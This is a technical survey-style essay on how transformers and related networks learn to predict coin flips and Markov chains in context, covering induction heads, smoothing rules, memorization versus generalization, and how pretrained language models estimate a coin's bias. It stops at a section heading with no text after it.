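In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained one two-layer transformer on coins whose probability of heads was either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal chances, and another on coins with any probability of heads between 0 and 1. The right prediction depends on which coins are possible. Suppose seven of ten flips land heads. If every probability is equally plausible, the add-one rule gives a 0.67 chance of heads on the next flip. If only the 0.2 and 0.8 coins are possible, the chance is 0.80, because the 0.8 coin is 256 times as likely as the 0.2 coin to produce that record.

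Each model stayed close to the best prediction for its own training coins at every bias and length tested. Feder and Urbanke also ran both models on the same sequences from 0.2 and 0.8 coins. Over 256 predictions, the model trained on just those two coins had a total log loss 2.293 bits lower than the other model's, and the exact calculation gives 2.290. A transformer therefore learns the estimate that suits its training coins rather than applying a built-in add-one rule.

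*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) describes a way to measure how sure a model is of a coin's bias, which even good predictions don't show. The researchers give a model 32 flips, let it generate 450 more, and repeat this 1,000 times. The share of heads in a long continuation is roughly one draw from the model's belief about the bias, so the spread of the shares indicates the model's uncertainty. With 16 heads in the 32 flips and a uniform prior, the exact belief has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points.

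### How attention counts flips

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. Within a layer, an attention head moves information between positions. It computes a score for the current position and every earlier one, exponentiates the scores, and divides each result by their sum to get weights that add up to one. It then outputs the weighted average of what it copies from each position. Training adjusts the numbers that determine the scores and what the head copies.

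A very simple attention head is enough to predict coin flips. If it gives every flip the same score, its average is the share of flips that came up heads, which is 3/6 after THHTHT.

The add-one rule also requires imaginary observations. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attention head can get these from the special marker that many models place at the start of every text. If the marker counts as half a head and half a tail, and gets twice the weight of a real flip, it adds one head and one tail to the record. The average after k heads in n flips then becomes (k+1)/(n+2).

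### The induction head

In a Markov chain of order 1, the next flip depends on the current one. The record THHTHT ends in tails, so the useful evidence is what followed earlier tails. Tails came up twice before, and heads followed both times. An attention head that averages all six flips gives 0.5, because the average doesn't depend on which flips came after tails.

An induction head uses two layers to find the flips that followed earlier occurrences of the latest flip. In the first layer, each position attends to the position just before it and copies its flip, so every position then holds its own flip and the preceding one. In the second layer, the last position compares its own flip with the preceding flip stored at every position. Matching positions get high scores, and the head averages the flips at those positions.

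| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | T | H | H | T | H | T |
| Preceding flip, copied by the first layer | none | T | H | H | T | H |
| Matches the current flip (T) | no | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Weight in the second layer | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 |

Both matching positions hold heads, so the average gives heads a probability of 1. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, write the estimate as a ratio of counts. For a sequence s₁ … s_T and a possible next symbol x, it is

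P(x) = (number of positions i with sᵢ₋₁ = s_T and sᵢ = x) ÷ (number of positions i with sᵢ₋₁ = s_T)

Researchers first described induction heads in models of ordinary text, where the heads copy what followed an earlier match. If "Marie Curie" appears early in a document, a later "Marie" raises the probability of "Curie". For Markov chains, the head has to average over all earlier matches. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) calls this version a statistical induction head. The importance of induction heads in large language models is harder to establish. Feder and Urbanke note that Olsson and colleagues (2022) had causal evidence linking induction heads to in-context learning in small attention-only models, but only correlational evidence in larger ones.

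A one-layer transformer can't do this efficiently. Before any attention, position 2 encodes only that it is the second flip and landed heads, so the last position can't use it to determine that tails came before. Sanford and colleagues (2024) proved that a one-layer model would need to be exponentially larger than a two-layer one to do the task. Edelman and colleagues trained one-layer models eight times longer than usual, and the models still did no better than predicting from overall frequencies.

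### Raw counts and smoothed counts

The induction head's estimate of 1 is too high. If every chance of heads after tails was equally plausible at the start, the add-one rule gives an estimate of only 3/4 after two heads in two tries. The rule applies separately to each context, meaning the recent flips that the prediction depends on. If x has followed a context in c of its N earlier appearances, the best estimate of the chance that x comes next is (c+1)/(N+2) for coin flips, or (c+1)/(N+S) for a chain with S symbols.

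The difference matters a great deal under log loss, which is infinite if tails comes up when the model gave it zero probability. Nichani and colleagues had to add a small constant to the model's predictions to keep the loss finite in their analysis.

A model that used raw counts would also sometimes assign a probability of 100% to one outcome of a fair coin flip. If a context has occurred twice, there is a one-half chance that the same outcome followed it both times. If it has occurred three times, the chance that the same outcome always followed is one-quarter. This problem is more common with longer contexts because each one occurs less often.

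Feder and Urbanke hypothesize that attention selects and counts the relevant tokens, and that the feed-forward network (the part of each layer that processes every position separately) does the smoothing, turning the counts into a forecast suited to the training data. Alternatively, attention can use the starting marker to do the smoothing itself.

### The stages of training

Edelman and colleagues followed two-layer, attention-only transformers as they learned to predict Markov chains. Most of their chains had two or three symbols, each sequence was 100 tokens long, and every set of transition probabilities was equally likely. At first the models gave all symbols the same probability. The loss then fell quickly to the level of a predictor that uses only how often each symbol appears in the sequence. It stayed near that level for a long time, then quickly fell again to close to the best possible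 loss.

Evidence from the models' predictions and attention patterns shows that they changed methods at that point. The researchers measured how far the predictions were from those of each method, and during the second fall the predictions moved away from those based on overall frequencies and towards those based on pair frequencies. The attention patterns also changed so that, by the end, each position in the first layer attended to the one before it, and the last position in the second layer attended to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol. Ten models with different random starting weights all went through the same stages, but the second fall came at different times.

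In the chain where heads follows heads 85% of the time and follows tails 35% of the time, switching from overall to pair frequencies reduces the average loss on a long record from 0.88 to 0.71 bits per flip. The switch doesn't help on a coin, because the model then estimates two probabilities instead of one, each from only part of the record. After 100 flips of a fair coin, the typical error of each estimate is about 7 percentage points, compared with 5 for the overall frequency.

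The evidence suggests that the plateau delays learning of the full solution rather than being a useful step towards it. Edelman and colleagues also trained models on chains with two equally common symbols, where overall frequencies don't help predict the next symbol. These models learned the pair method much faster and had no long plateau, even when the researchers tested them on the original mix of chains.

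### Why gradient descent finds the circuit

Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly changes each weight in the direction that most reduces the loss. An induction head needs one layer to copy the preceding flip and a later layer to compare that copy with the current flip, and neither part is useful without the other.

Nichani and colleagues proved that training can still find the combination in a simplified two-layer model. They started the second layer with a very weak tendency to match identical symbols, and the first with equal attention to all earlier positions, so each position held an average of the past. The gradient increases attention fastest to the earlier position that carries the most information about the current token. In a Markov chain, that is the predecessor, because each further random step can only reduce the information about a token. Attention to the predecessor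 therefore grows until it takes up nearly all the weight. The researchers then trained the second layer, which sharpened the matching.

For a chain with two outcomes, this can be worked out exactly. Let λ be the chance of heads after heads minus the chance of heads after tails. Nichani and colleagues derive a formula in which the push towards looking back d flips is proportional to λᵈ⁺¹. The 85/35 chain has λ = 0.5, which gives 0.25 for one flip back, 0.125 for two and 0.0625 for three. A chain with the two chances swapped has λ = −0.5, which gives 0.25, −0.125 and 0.0625. Averaging over both chains cancels the push towards looking two flips back but leaves a weak push towards looking three back.

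This explains a puzzling result in the experiments by Edelman and colleagues. Before their models reached the solution, they attended more to tokens an odd number of positions back, although only the immediately preceding token matters.

The gradient on the first layer is also proportional to the strength of the matching in the second. When there is almost no matching, the first layer therefore gets almost no signal about which positions to attend to, which helps explain the long plateau. Edelman and colleagues likewise found that the second layer starts to learn first in a simplified model, but their evidence for full transformers was less clear.

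The trained model in the proof also predicts chains unlike those in its training data, provided that no transition is too rare, as expected of a method that only counts. But the proof depends on training the layers one after the other, and ordinary training changes them together. The proof shows one way the circuit can form, and the experiments suggest that ordinary training does something similar.

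### Chains of higher order

In a chain of order k, the head has to match the last k tokens. Nichani and colleagues give the first layer k heads, each copying the token at a different distance. Rajaraman and colleagues (2024) used only one head per layer but needed three layers. Ekbote, Makkuva and colleagues (2025) proved in *What One Cannot, Two Can* that two layers with one head each are enough for any order.

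Their construction encodes several flips in one weighted average. For order 2, the attention head in the first layer gives the preceding flip a weight of 1/4 and the one before it a weight of 3/4. The weighted share of heads is 1 if both flips were heads, 3/4 if only the older one was, 1/4 if only the more recent one was, and 0 if neither was, so each context has its own code. The second layer must compare these codes with the code for the current context, which includes the latest flip. The feed-forward network between the layers computes the current context's code by removing the oldest flip from the average, adding the latest and rescaling.

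This needs very precise matching. The second layer scores two codes by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical contexts. The code for two heads in a row scores 0.95 against the code for heads then tails. To ignore similar contexts like this, the attention head has to multiply the scores by a large number, and the model must store its weights more precisely as the order grows.

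The result shows what the network can represent. Ekbote and colleagues' proof that gradient descent finds the solution covers only order 1, in a reduced version of the model. A transformer that they trained on chains of order 3 developed the predicted pattern: it attended to the last three tokens, most strongly to the farthest. Edelman and colleagues' models with one head per layer could not get beyond pair frequencies on chains of order 2, probably because they had no feed-forward network. With three heads per layer, models reached nearly the best possible loss, after separate stages for single symbols, pairs and triples.

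Two layers are not always enough when the structure is harder to detect. In one of Feder and Urbanke's tasks, each of 16 symbols stood for a hidden pair of values, each value followed its own Markov chain, and the code changed with every sequence. After 1,024 tokens, two-layer models lost about 0.14 bits per token compared with a predictor that knew the true probabilities, more than the 0.124 lost by a predictor that ignored the hidden pairs. Eight-layer models, which also trained for longer, lost 0.040, close to the best possible 0.038.

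### Counting without looking back

Mamba is a type of network that reads a sequence in order and updates a fixed-size memory, whereas a transformer can attend to any earlier token. *From Markov to Laplace* (Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) found that a single layer of Mamba learns to predict Markov chains almost perfectly. Its predictions follow the add-constant rule, (c+a)/(N+2a) for two symbols, where the constant a depends on how the researchers drew the training chains. After two heads in two flips, the rule gives heads a probability of 0.75 if a is 1 and 0.83 if a is 0.5. In the same experiments, a two-layer transformer also followed the rule, though less closely, and a one-layer transformer failed.

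The Mamba layer can do this alone because it has a convolution, which combines the last few tokens at each step. With a window of two tokens, the layer can add each pair to a table of counts in memory as it occurs. It then predicts the next symbol from the counts for the current one. The model failed when the researchers removed the convolution, but a version that kept it and dropped most other components did as well as the full model. For a chain of order k, the window has to cover k + 1 tokens.

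A network with a running memory needs counts for every context, and a chain of order 10 with two symbols has 1,024 contexts. Bondaschi and colleagues proved that the size of any such network must grow in proportion to 2ᵏ for a two-symbol chain of order k. A transformer avoids this growth because it keeps the sequence itself and counts only the matches for the current context.

Mamba and transformers both learn from training how long to keep old evidence. Bondaschi and colleagues trained Mamba on sequences in which a special symbol announced a new chain, and the model learned to clear its counts whenever the symbol appeared. Feder and Urbanke's transformers trained only on sources that never changed, and they learned to weight old and new evidence equally, which is the right policy for such sources. When the researchers replaced the source after 256 tokens without any signal, the models kept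 averaging old and new evidence together. At token 1,024, they still lost about 0.35 bits more per token than they would have without the change. This matched an earlier calculation for a predictor that assumes a constant source.

### Falling back on shorter contexts

Most earlier studies of induction heads assumed that attention goes only to exact matches. D'Angelo and colleagues studied the case where non-matches also get some attention. A match then gets w times as much attention as a non-match, where w depends on the size of the learned attention weights.

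In the record THHTHT, two flips match the current context because they follow a T, and both are heads. Of the three other flips that have a predecessor, one is heads. The attention head's estimate of the probability of heads is therefore (2w+1)/(2w+3). With w = 1, matching flips get no extra weight, and the estimate is 0.60, the share of heads among all five flips. The estimate is 0.75 with w = 2.5, 0.91 with w = 10 and 0.99 with w = 100. As w grows, it approaches 1, the share of heads among the two matching flips.

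When the context is longer than one flip, each matching flip multiplies a position's weight by w. A position that matches one of the last two flips gets w, and one that matches both gets w². If the full context has never occurred before, the prediction depends on partial matches. Older language models, which counted short runs of words, also mixed estimates from long and short runs, but usually in fixed proportions. In an induction head, the proportions depend on how many matches of each kind the sequence contains.

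D'Angelo and colleagues tested this on Markov chains of order 2 with five symbols, which have 25 contexts. With very sharp attention, the hand-built model behaved like raw counting and did badly on short sequences. With softer attention, adjusted to sequence length, its predictions were close to the best possible. Trained transformers behaved the same way, and their attention was spread over exact and partial matches, as predicted. When sequences began with a marker, trained models used it to add imaginary counts instead.

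In other chains in the study, what followed one context helped predict what followed others ending in the same symbol. Partial matches were therefore informative, and trained models used them even when a marker was available. These models did better than any add-constant rule. They also gave more weight to a match on the latest symbol than to a match on the one before, which fits how the researchers generated these chains.

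### How the fallback limits chance matches, and where it breaks

Suppose a model that can match five-flip contexts has seen 100 flips of a fair coin. The current context has occurred three times, about the expected number, and heads followed each time. If half of the other positions hold heads, the induction head would give these predictions:

| Extra weight per matching flip (w) | Probability of heads |
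|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.98 |

Soft attention keeps the prediction near 0.5 because many partial matches outweigh the three exact ones. But if the source is a chain of order 5 with unrelated contexts, the add-one rule gives 0.80, and a head with w = 2 fails to use most of its evidence. We can't tell from the three matches alone which source produced them. The head's response depends on its learned weights, and therefore on its training sequences.

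The fallback also becomes harmful as the record grows if w stays the same, because partial matches accumulate as fast as exact ones and keep their influence. For the 85/35 chain, w = 2.5 gave the right answer after six flips. On a very long record, the attention head with the same w would predict heads with probability 0.78 after heads and 0.59 after tails, when the true values are 0.85 and 0.35. D'Angelo and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the weight needed to imitate the add-one rule. For two symbols and order 1, the formula gives half the length of the sequence, or 3 after six flips and 500 after a thousand.

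The marker avoids this problem because its contribution stays the same size as real matches accumulate. But it always pulls towards equal probabilities, even when related contexts suggest better ones. D'Angelo and colleagues proved their results for a simplified transformer on artificial chains. They found the same mechanism in standard two-layer models, but have not extended the analysis to large models or natural text.

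Learning to use order makes even a well-trained model worse at predicting independent tokens. Feder and Urbanke trained a four-layer transformer on 64-symbol sequences. One in nine had independent tokens, and the rest were Markov chains. They trained another model on the same sequences in shuffled order, so it could learn only frequencies. After 64 tokens of a chain with fairly strong dependence, the model trained on the true order saved 0.263 bits on the next prediction, close to the calculated saving of 0.262. On independent tokens, it did worse than the shuffled model at every length measured. The best possible predictor for that mix of sequences has the same disadvantage, because it has to allow from the start for the possibility that order matters.

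## Why can training make a transformer see structure in a random sequence?

A transformer trained on a family of sequences treats every new sequence as a member of that family. How far a record such as HHTHHTHHTH should move its forecast depends on the prior probability of a repeating source, which for a trained model is the share of such sources in its training data. Giving heads a probability of 0.98 on the next flip is right if one training sequence in a hundred came from a repeating source, but too high if only one in ten thousand did.

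Coin flips can differ mildly or severely from a model's training data. If the difference is mild, the model uses some of its evidence to estimate the effects of contexts that turn out not to matter. The difference is severe if nothing in the training data behaved like a coin.

### The price of tracking longer contexts

Suppose a predictor estimates a coin's bias θ from the share of heads in m flips. The average squared error of this estimate is θ(1 − θ)/m, and a small error e adds about e²/(2θ(1 − θ) ln 2) bits to the expected log loss. The θ(1 − θ) factors cancel, so the expected extra loss on the next flip is about 0.72/m bits. Over n flips, this adds up to about ½ log₂ n bits, because 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/n grows like the natural logarithm of n.

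A predictor of order k makes a separate estimate for each of the 2ᵏ possible runs of k flips. With a fair coin, each of these contexts comes up about n/2ᵏ times, so the total extra loss is about

(2ᵏ/2) × log₂(n/2ᵏ)

For 100 flips, this gives:

| Order k | Contexts | Flips per context | Extra loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 50 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 25 | 9.3 |
| 3 | 8 | 12.5 | 14.6 |

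The formula leaves out a constant for each context and applies only when every context occurs many times. The add-one rule does better than the table on a fair coin because it starts at one half, the coin's true probability of heads. Its exact average excess loss over 100 flips is about 2.3 bits at order 0 and about 7 bits at order 3. For a rule that adds half a head and half a tail, *Context Tree Switching* (2011) guarantees that the loss on any sequence of n flips is at most ½ log₂ n + 1 bits more than that of the best fixed bias, or 4.3 bits more over 100 flips.

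All of this loss can arise without a belief in any particular pattern. An order-3 predictor has 12 or 13 flips for each three-flip context, and the share of heads among them typically differs from one half by 14 percentage points. Its forecasts therefore rise and fall with the last three flips, and an experimenter who looked only at those forecasts would see something much like pattern hunting.

### Why weighing several orders is cheap

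A predictor can average the predictions of an order-0 and an order-3 predictor, starting with equal weight on each and shifting weight towards whichever has given the flips more probability. The average always gives the full record at least half the probability that the order-0 predictor gives it. Halving a probability adds one bit to the loss, so on a coin the average loses at most one bit more than the order-0 predictor. By the formula above, the average loses at most 4.3 bits, against 14.6 for order 3 alone.

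If the initial weight on order 0 is w instead of one half, the extra loss is at most log₂(1/w) bits, or 6.6 bits when w is 0.01. The extra loss stops growing because the order-3 predictor's weight relative to the order-0 predictor halves with each additional bit by which its total loss exceeds the order-0 predictor's.

Context tree weighting applies the same idea at every context. The recursion in *On Prediction Using Variable Order Markov Models* (2011) gives half the weight at each context to stopping there and half to looking one flip further back. With a limit of five flips, the method averages over 458,330 ways of dividing the past into contexts. On coin flips, it still loses at most one bit more than a predictor that only counts heads.

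When order does matter, using the last flip soon saves more bits than it adds. In the 85/35 chain, it saves about 17 bits over 100 flips, while estimating the second probability adds about 2. The saving grows in proportion to the length of the record, but the added bits grow only with its logarithm.

Transformers can learn to weigh orders in this way if training favors it. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, trained a transformer on an equal mix of order-1 and order-3 chains. Any order-1 chain is also an order-3 chain in which the two older symbols make no difference, so the model could have used order-3 counts throughout. Instead, its predictions came closest to pair frequencies on new order-1 chains and to the frequencies of four-symbol runs on new order-3 chains. A Bayesian average over the two orders behaves the same way. On order-1 chains it favors order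 1, because order 3 fits no better and is penalized for its extra contexts.

The researchers also trained models only on order-3 chains. Given order-1 sequences, these models kept using order-3 counts, which made their predictions less accurate because they distinguished between contexts that made no difference. The preference for the simpler explanation therefore came from the training mixture and not from the architecture alone. Models learned to use pair frequencies for order-1 sequences even when these made up only a tenth of the training data. Too many order-1 chains, however, made the order-3 counts slow or difficult to learn.

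The results of Deora and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on chains with real dependence would keep tracking the last flip of a coin, however long the record, though they did not test coins, which are chains of order 0. Feder and Urbanke mention work by Zhou and colleagues (2026) that comes closer to the general case. Zhou and colleagues built a transformer that performs exact context tree weighting, and found that trained models with two or more layers can learn to predict chains whose order varies with the context.

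### Memorizing and generalizing predictors

So far, the predictors have had to learn each source's probabilities from the record. If training keeps reusing the same sources, a model can store their probabilities and then only has to work out which source produced the current sequence. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) defines two ideal predictors for this situation. In the paper's simplest task, each sequence is a series of draws from one of D urns, each holding a fixed mix of coloured balls. An urn with only two colours is equivalent to a coin.

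The memorizing predictor assumes that the record came from one of the D training sources. It weights each source w by its probability given the record, and averages what the sources predict:

P(x) = Σ p(w | record) × p(x | w)

The generalizing predictor takes the same average over every source the researchers could have drawn, not only those they drew. If they drew the urns uniformly, the result is the add-one rule. Both predictors follow Bayes' rule and differ only in which sources they average over. Feder and Urbanke's model for coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8 is a memorizing predictor, and their model for coins of any bias is a generalizing one.

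Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, object to the word "memorizing" and call such a model "specialised", because it stores the sources rather than the training sequences and predicts new sequences from those sources very well. The objection is fair, but either name fits a predictor that can't allow for a source that wasn't in its training data.

Suppose such a predictor was trained on just two chains, equally often, and then sees flips of a fair coin. Each flip repeats the one before with probability 0.8 in the streaky chain and 0.3 in the alternating chain. The fair coin produces roughly equal numbers of repeats and switches. One repeat and one switch together have probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 in the streaky chain and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 in the alternating one, so each such pair multiplies the odds in favour of the alternating chain by 1.31.

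| Flips after the first, half of them repeats | Probability of the alternating chain | Predicted chance of a switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| 100 | above 0.999 | 0.70 |

The correct value in the last column is always 0.50, so the predictor starts close to it and moves away as it sees more flips. Once it has settled on the alternating chain, it loses 0.13 bits per flip for the rest of the sequence. Given the same balanced record, the generalizing predictor would learn that the chance of a switch is about one half.

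Luck can also lead the memorizing predictor to the opposite conclusion. About one fair-coin record in ten has 57 or more repeats in 100, and these records favour the streaky chain. The predictor calculates correctly and goes wrong only because a fair coin is not among its options. If training had included a fair coin as often as each chain, a balanced record of 100 flips would favour the coin over the alternating chain by about 6,000 to 1.

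### Diversity, training time and context length

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, examined when real transformers behave like this. They trained two-layer models on fixed sets of 4 to 2,048 Markov chains with ten symbols, then tested them on chains from the set and on new ones. The same four algorithms accounted for the models' predictions. Two recognize a training chain and two estimate a new one, using the frequencies of either single symbols or pairs.

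Two tests distinguished the algorithms. The first shuffled the sequence, which makes the predictions worse only if the model uses the order of symbols. The second tested for recognition by giving the model a sequence from a new chain and checking whether its predictions were closer to the training chains than to an equally large set of fresh chains. A weighted average of the four algorithms reproduced the models' output almost exactly, so the algorithms compete within one model rather than simply replacing each other.

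Models trained on few chains predicted those chains well and new ones badly. After about 800 training steps, the error on new chains fell abruptly at around 64 training chains, and models trained on more chains than that predicted both kinds almost equally well. A model trained on 128 chains formed an induction head, which counts what followed the current symbol, after about 600 steps. It then predicted new chains well for a while, but with more training its error on them rose again while its error on the training chains kept falling. The model slowly went back to recognizing training chains because that gives a lower training loss than estimating them from scratch.

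The error on new chains also depended on the length of the record. With 32 training chains and enough training, it rose at first as the record grew, then fell. On short records the model relied mostly on recognizing a chain from its pairs, and on longer ones symbol frequencies gained influence. Park and colleagues explain why a longer record can increase the error of a model that relies on recognition. For chains with ten symbols, the closest training chain is usually a worse match for a new chain than the plain average of all the training chains. The model's forecast starts near that average and moves toward a single chain as the record grows. The same thing happens in the two-chain table above, where the initial forecast of 0.45 is better than the final 0.70.

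They also gave models a record that repeated 0, 1, 2. A model in its pair-counting stage continued the pattern with 100% accuracy. After more training restored recognition, the same model assigned the record to the training chain with the most similar transitions and generated a different sequence, so its accuracy fell to a third. The predictor in the worked case predicts a pattern that isn't there for the same reason.

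The two-symbol results are the most relevant to coin flips. Even with 2,048 two-symbol chains, estimating from the record never became the dominant method. This would do little harm for coins, because two probabilities describe such a chain, so 2,048 random ones cover the possibilities densely. The chain nearest to a fair coin would on average be only about one percentage point away from it, whereas with four chains the distance would typically be about 25 points. Recognition therefore does harm when the training set is small or the sources are complicated.

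### Fit against complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues asked why models ever learn the generalizing predictor, given that the memorizing one has the lower training loss. They treat training as the gradual accumulation of evidence about which predictor to use. After N training steps, the log-odds in favour of the memorizing predictor are

γN¹⁻ᵅ × ΔL − ΔK

Here ΔL is the memorizing predictor's advantage in average loss on the training data, and ΔK is the penalty for its greater complexity. To estimate ΔK, the researchers compressed each predictor's code and data and raised the compressed sizes to a power. The only fitted numbers are α, γ and this power.

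Early in training, the complexity penalty outweighs the evidence for a better fit, so the generalizing predictor has more influence on the output. That evidence keeps growing, and the memorizing predictor eventually dominates. More sources make the memorizing predictor more complex and delay the switch, and the delay grows faster than the number of sources. The formula's predictions closely matched the transformers' output, with an average rank correlation of 0.97 on the urn task. Wider networks memorized more, and their fitted complexity penalty was smaller. However, the formula measures complexity by the length of a compressed program, which is only a rough stand-in for how hard something is for a transformer to learn. The researchers also fitted the formula to sequences from training sources, so it does not directly describe what a model does with an unfamiliar coin.

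Cagnetta and Christensen reach a similar conclusion for independent draws without assuming a preference for simplicity. The add-one rule is a simple function of the counts, and the amount of data a model needs to learn it does not depend on the number of sources. Storing the sources takes more data as their number grows, and starts to help once there are more training tokens than probabilities defining the sources. For 512 sources with 32 symbols each, that is about 16,000 tokens. One-layer transformers switched from the add-one rule to the stored sources at the predicted scale. If the training data keep growing, a model must therefore lose its ability to handle new sources, unless something such as its size or training budget prevents it from storing the old ones.

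Researchers disagree about what sets the diversity threshold. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) attributes it to the speeds at which different parts of the network learn, rather than to a limit on what the network can store. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* finds a role for both. In its models, the induction head developed before the ability to recognize individual chains when there were more than about 94 chains. Slowing the induction head's learning roughly doubled that number, and giving the network the identity of each chain, which speeds up memorizing, raised it about tenfold. Between 94 and about 7,000 chains, the models generalized first and memorized later. Above 7,000, the network apparently can't store the chains and should keep generalizing however long it trains.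 The 7,000 figure is an extrapolation from how long the switch to memorizing took with fewer chains.

### Thresholds of model size and data

A larger model can need more training chains before it learns to estimate from context, but a model can also be too small to learn this. When Park and colleagues made their models four times as wide, the number of chains needed for pair counting to appear rose sixteenfold, to 1,024. Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025), in *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, trained models of widths from 8 to 512 on between 1 and 10,000 chains with 30 symbols. Models trained on few chains memorized them, especially the wide models. Models with a width of 32 or less, when trained on many chains, learned neither the chains nor a method for estimating new ones. Only models with enough width and enough chains learned to estimate transition probabilities from the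 record, and this ability appeared suddenly.

Variety in the data is what matters, and it can come from a single source. Lepage and colleagues also trained a model on one chain but relabelled its 30 symbols at random for every sequence. Storing the transitions no longer helped, and the model predicted new chains about as well as one trained on a fresh chain every time.

A model trained on many different chains can still predict random sequences poorly if those chains are all of one kind. In the main experiments, all the training chains were sparse, meaning that each symbol had only a few likely successors. The best estimate for such chains comes from the add-constant rule with a small constant, (c + 0.1)/(N + 3). After one symbol has followed another a single time, this rule gives a probability of 0.28 that the same symbol will follow next time. If the 30 symbols were independent and equally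 likely, the true probability would be 0.03.

The researchers then tested the models on chains with more even transitions, which made them closer to random sequences. Errors grew considerably as the chains became less like those used in training. Errors grew less in a model that received a new random code for every symbol in each sequence, which suggests that the way a model represents its input can limit the increase.

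### What carries over to models trained on text

None of these training experiments used human text, so we can only infer what they imply for large language models. Human text contains many repeated names, list formats, and whole lines of code and legal boilerplate, but comparatively few long records of real coin flips. If large models resemble the small ones, they should assign repeated patterns a prior probability that is reasonable for documents but too high for coin flips.

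How long the head start lasts depends on whether the family of sources the model learned includes independent flips. If it includes them with an initial weight of only one in a thousand, the argument about weighing orders limits the extra prediction loss to 10 bits in total, and the influence of order should fade as the record grows. If no source in the model's training behaves like a coin, the model may instead settle on the closest source it learned and give that source more weight with every flip. Experiments can tell these cases apart by checking whether order effects shrink on longer records.

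The wording of the prompt also changes which family seems relevant. The word "coin" should favour independence, but many of the flips in human text may be invented, and people tend to think sequences look random when they alternate too often. A model that learned from such lists would correctly expect extra switches in them, but that expectation would be wrong for a real coin.

It is harder to infer whether a large model would recognize sources or estimate them, because the diversity of text favours estimation while the size of the models favours recognition. Park and colleagues report some direct evidence in an appendix. They gave Llama-3.1 models records from ten-symbol Markov chains, written as digits. Without any hint about the source, the models predicted better than is possible from symbol frequencies alone, but worse than is possible from pair frequencies. Accuracy improved from the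 8-billion-parameter model to the 405-billion one, and telling the 70-billion model that the process was Markovian helped it considerably. So these models do estimate order from the record to some extent, but the researchers did not determine which algorithm they use, and every record contained real order.

GPT-4 showed some sign of preferring simple explanations. Deora and colleagues gave it strings of five to seven bits with labels that fitted both of two rules, "copy the first bit" and "take the majority of three other bits". On new strings where the rules disagreed, its answers followed the copying rule. When the examples fitted only the majority rule, its answers agreed more with that rule. A preference for simplicity would protect a model from seeing patterns in coin flips that aren't there. But copying is also one of the most common regularities in text, so GPT-4 may have favored the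 copying rule because it was familiar rather than because it was simple.

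## How well do pretrained language models estimate a coin's bias from its flips?

A transformer trained only on coin flips can accurately learn how the biases of its training coins were distributed. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* describes one trained on coins whose biases were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. When the model generated sequences from an empty prompt, their shares of heads were spread about evenly from 0 to 1. When it continued a record of 5 heads in 32 flips, the shares of heads in its continuations closely followed the exact Bayesian distribution, whose mean is 6/34, or about 0.18. Pretrained language models learned from human text instead, so they may start with different expectations about coins and weigh the flips differently.

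### Before the first flip

Gupta and colleagues tested base and chat versions of several open models with at most 12 billion parameters, averaging results over 50 wordings of the prompt. When shown no flips, every model favoured heads, and base models generally gave it a probability of 60 to 80%. Some models represent "heads" as one token but "tails" as two, which suggests that "tails" is less common in the text used to build their vocabularies.

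The researchers then added a sentence stating how often the coin lands on heads. The base models largely ignored it and still gave heads a probability of about 70%. The chat models did somewhat better, especially when the stated figure was 0% or 100%, but they still leaned towards heads. In Pythia, a family of base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the larger models followed the stated bias no better than the smaller ones.

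Li and colleagues offer a partial explanation: a stated bias can have little effect on next-token probabilities. In the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of heads on the next flip followed the share of heads in a list of flips, but it moved by only 0.01 for each unit of change in a stated rate. The model still used the stated rate when asked about the next hundred tosses. Other models' next-flip probabilities responded more to the stated rate. In Qwen3-8B, the probability of heads moved by 0.38 for each unit of change in the stated rate, nearly as much as the 0.45 for listed flips.

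A model's next-token probabilities can follow a stated bias more closely after the model writes out some flips. When the prompt told Qwen3-8B what probability of heads to assume, its forecast for the next flip moved by 0.10 per unit of change in that probability. After the model had written out sixteen flips, the forecast moved by 0.93 per unit. The generated flips reflected the instruction, and the model then treated them as observed flips.

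### What a record of flips adds

In experiments by Gupta and colleagues, the models' forecasts moved closer to a coin's true bias when the prompt listed earlier flips. Three flips were enough for a clear improvement, but the forecasts were still off after 100. Some of that error is unavoidable, because if a coin lands heads 20% of the time, the share of heads in 100 flips typically differs from 20% by 4 percentage points. Larger models were no better at using the flips. With a 20% coin, the largest Pythia model mostly had bigger errors than the smaller ones.

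Later models can do well with longer records. Chlon and colleagues gave chat versions of Qwen2.5 records of 256 zeros and ones, and compared their forecasts with those of the rule that adds half a head and half a tail to the counts. The 7-billion-parameter model's forecasts differed from the rule's by about 4 percentage points on average, and the 14-billion-parameter model's by about 3. Their log loss was higher than the rule's by 0.020 and 0.011 bits per prediction, respectively. These figures slightly understate the models' errors, because the researchers mixed each forecast with 1% of an even split to avoid infinite log loss.

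The Qwen models also seemed to smooth their estimates when they had seen few flips. After four flips, the raw share of heads was 0 or 1 in about half the test cases. The models' forecasts, averaged over different orders of the same flips, were much closer to the smoothed rule than to the raw share.

### How quickly old flips lose weight

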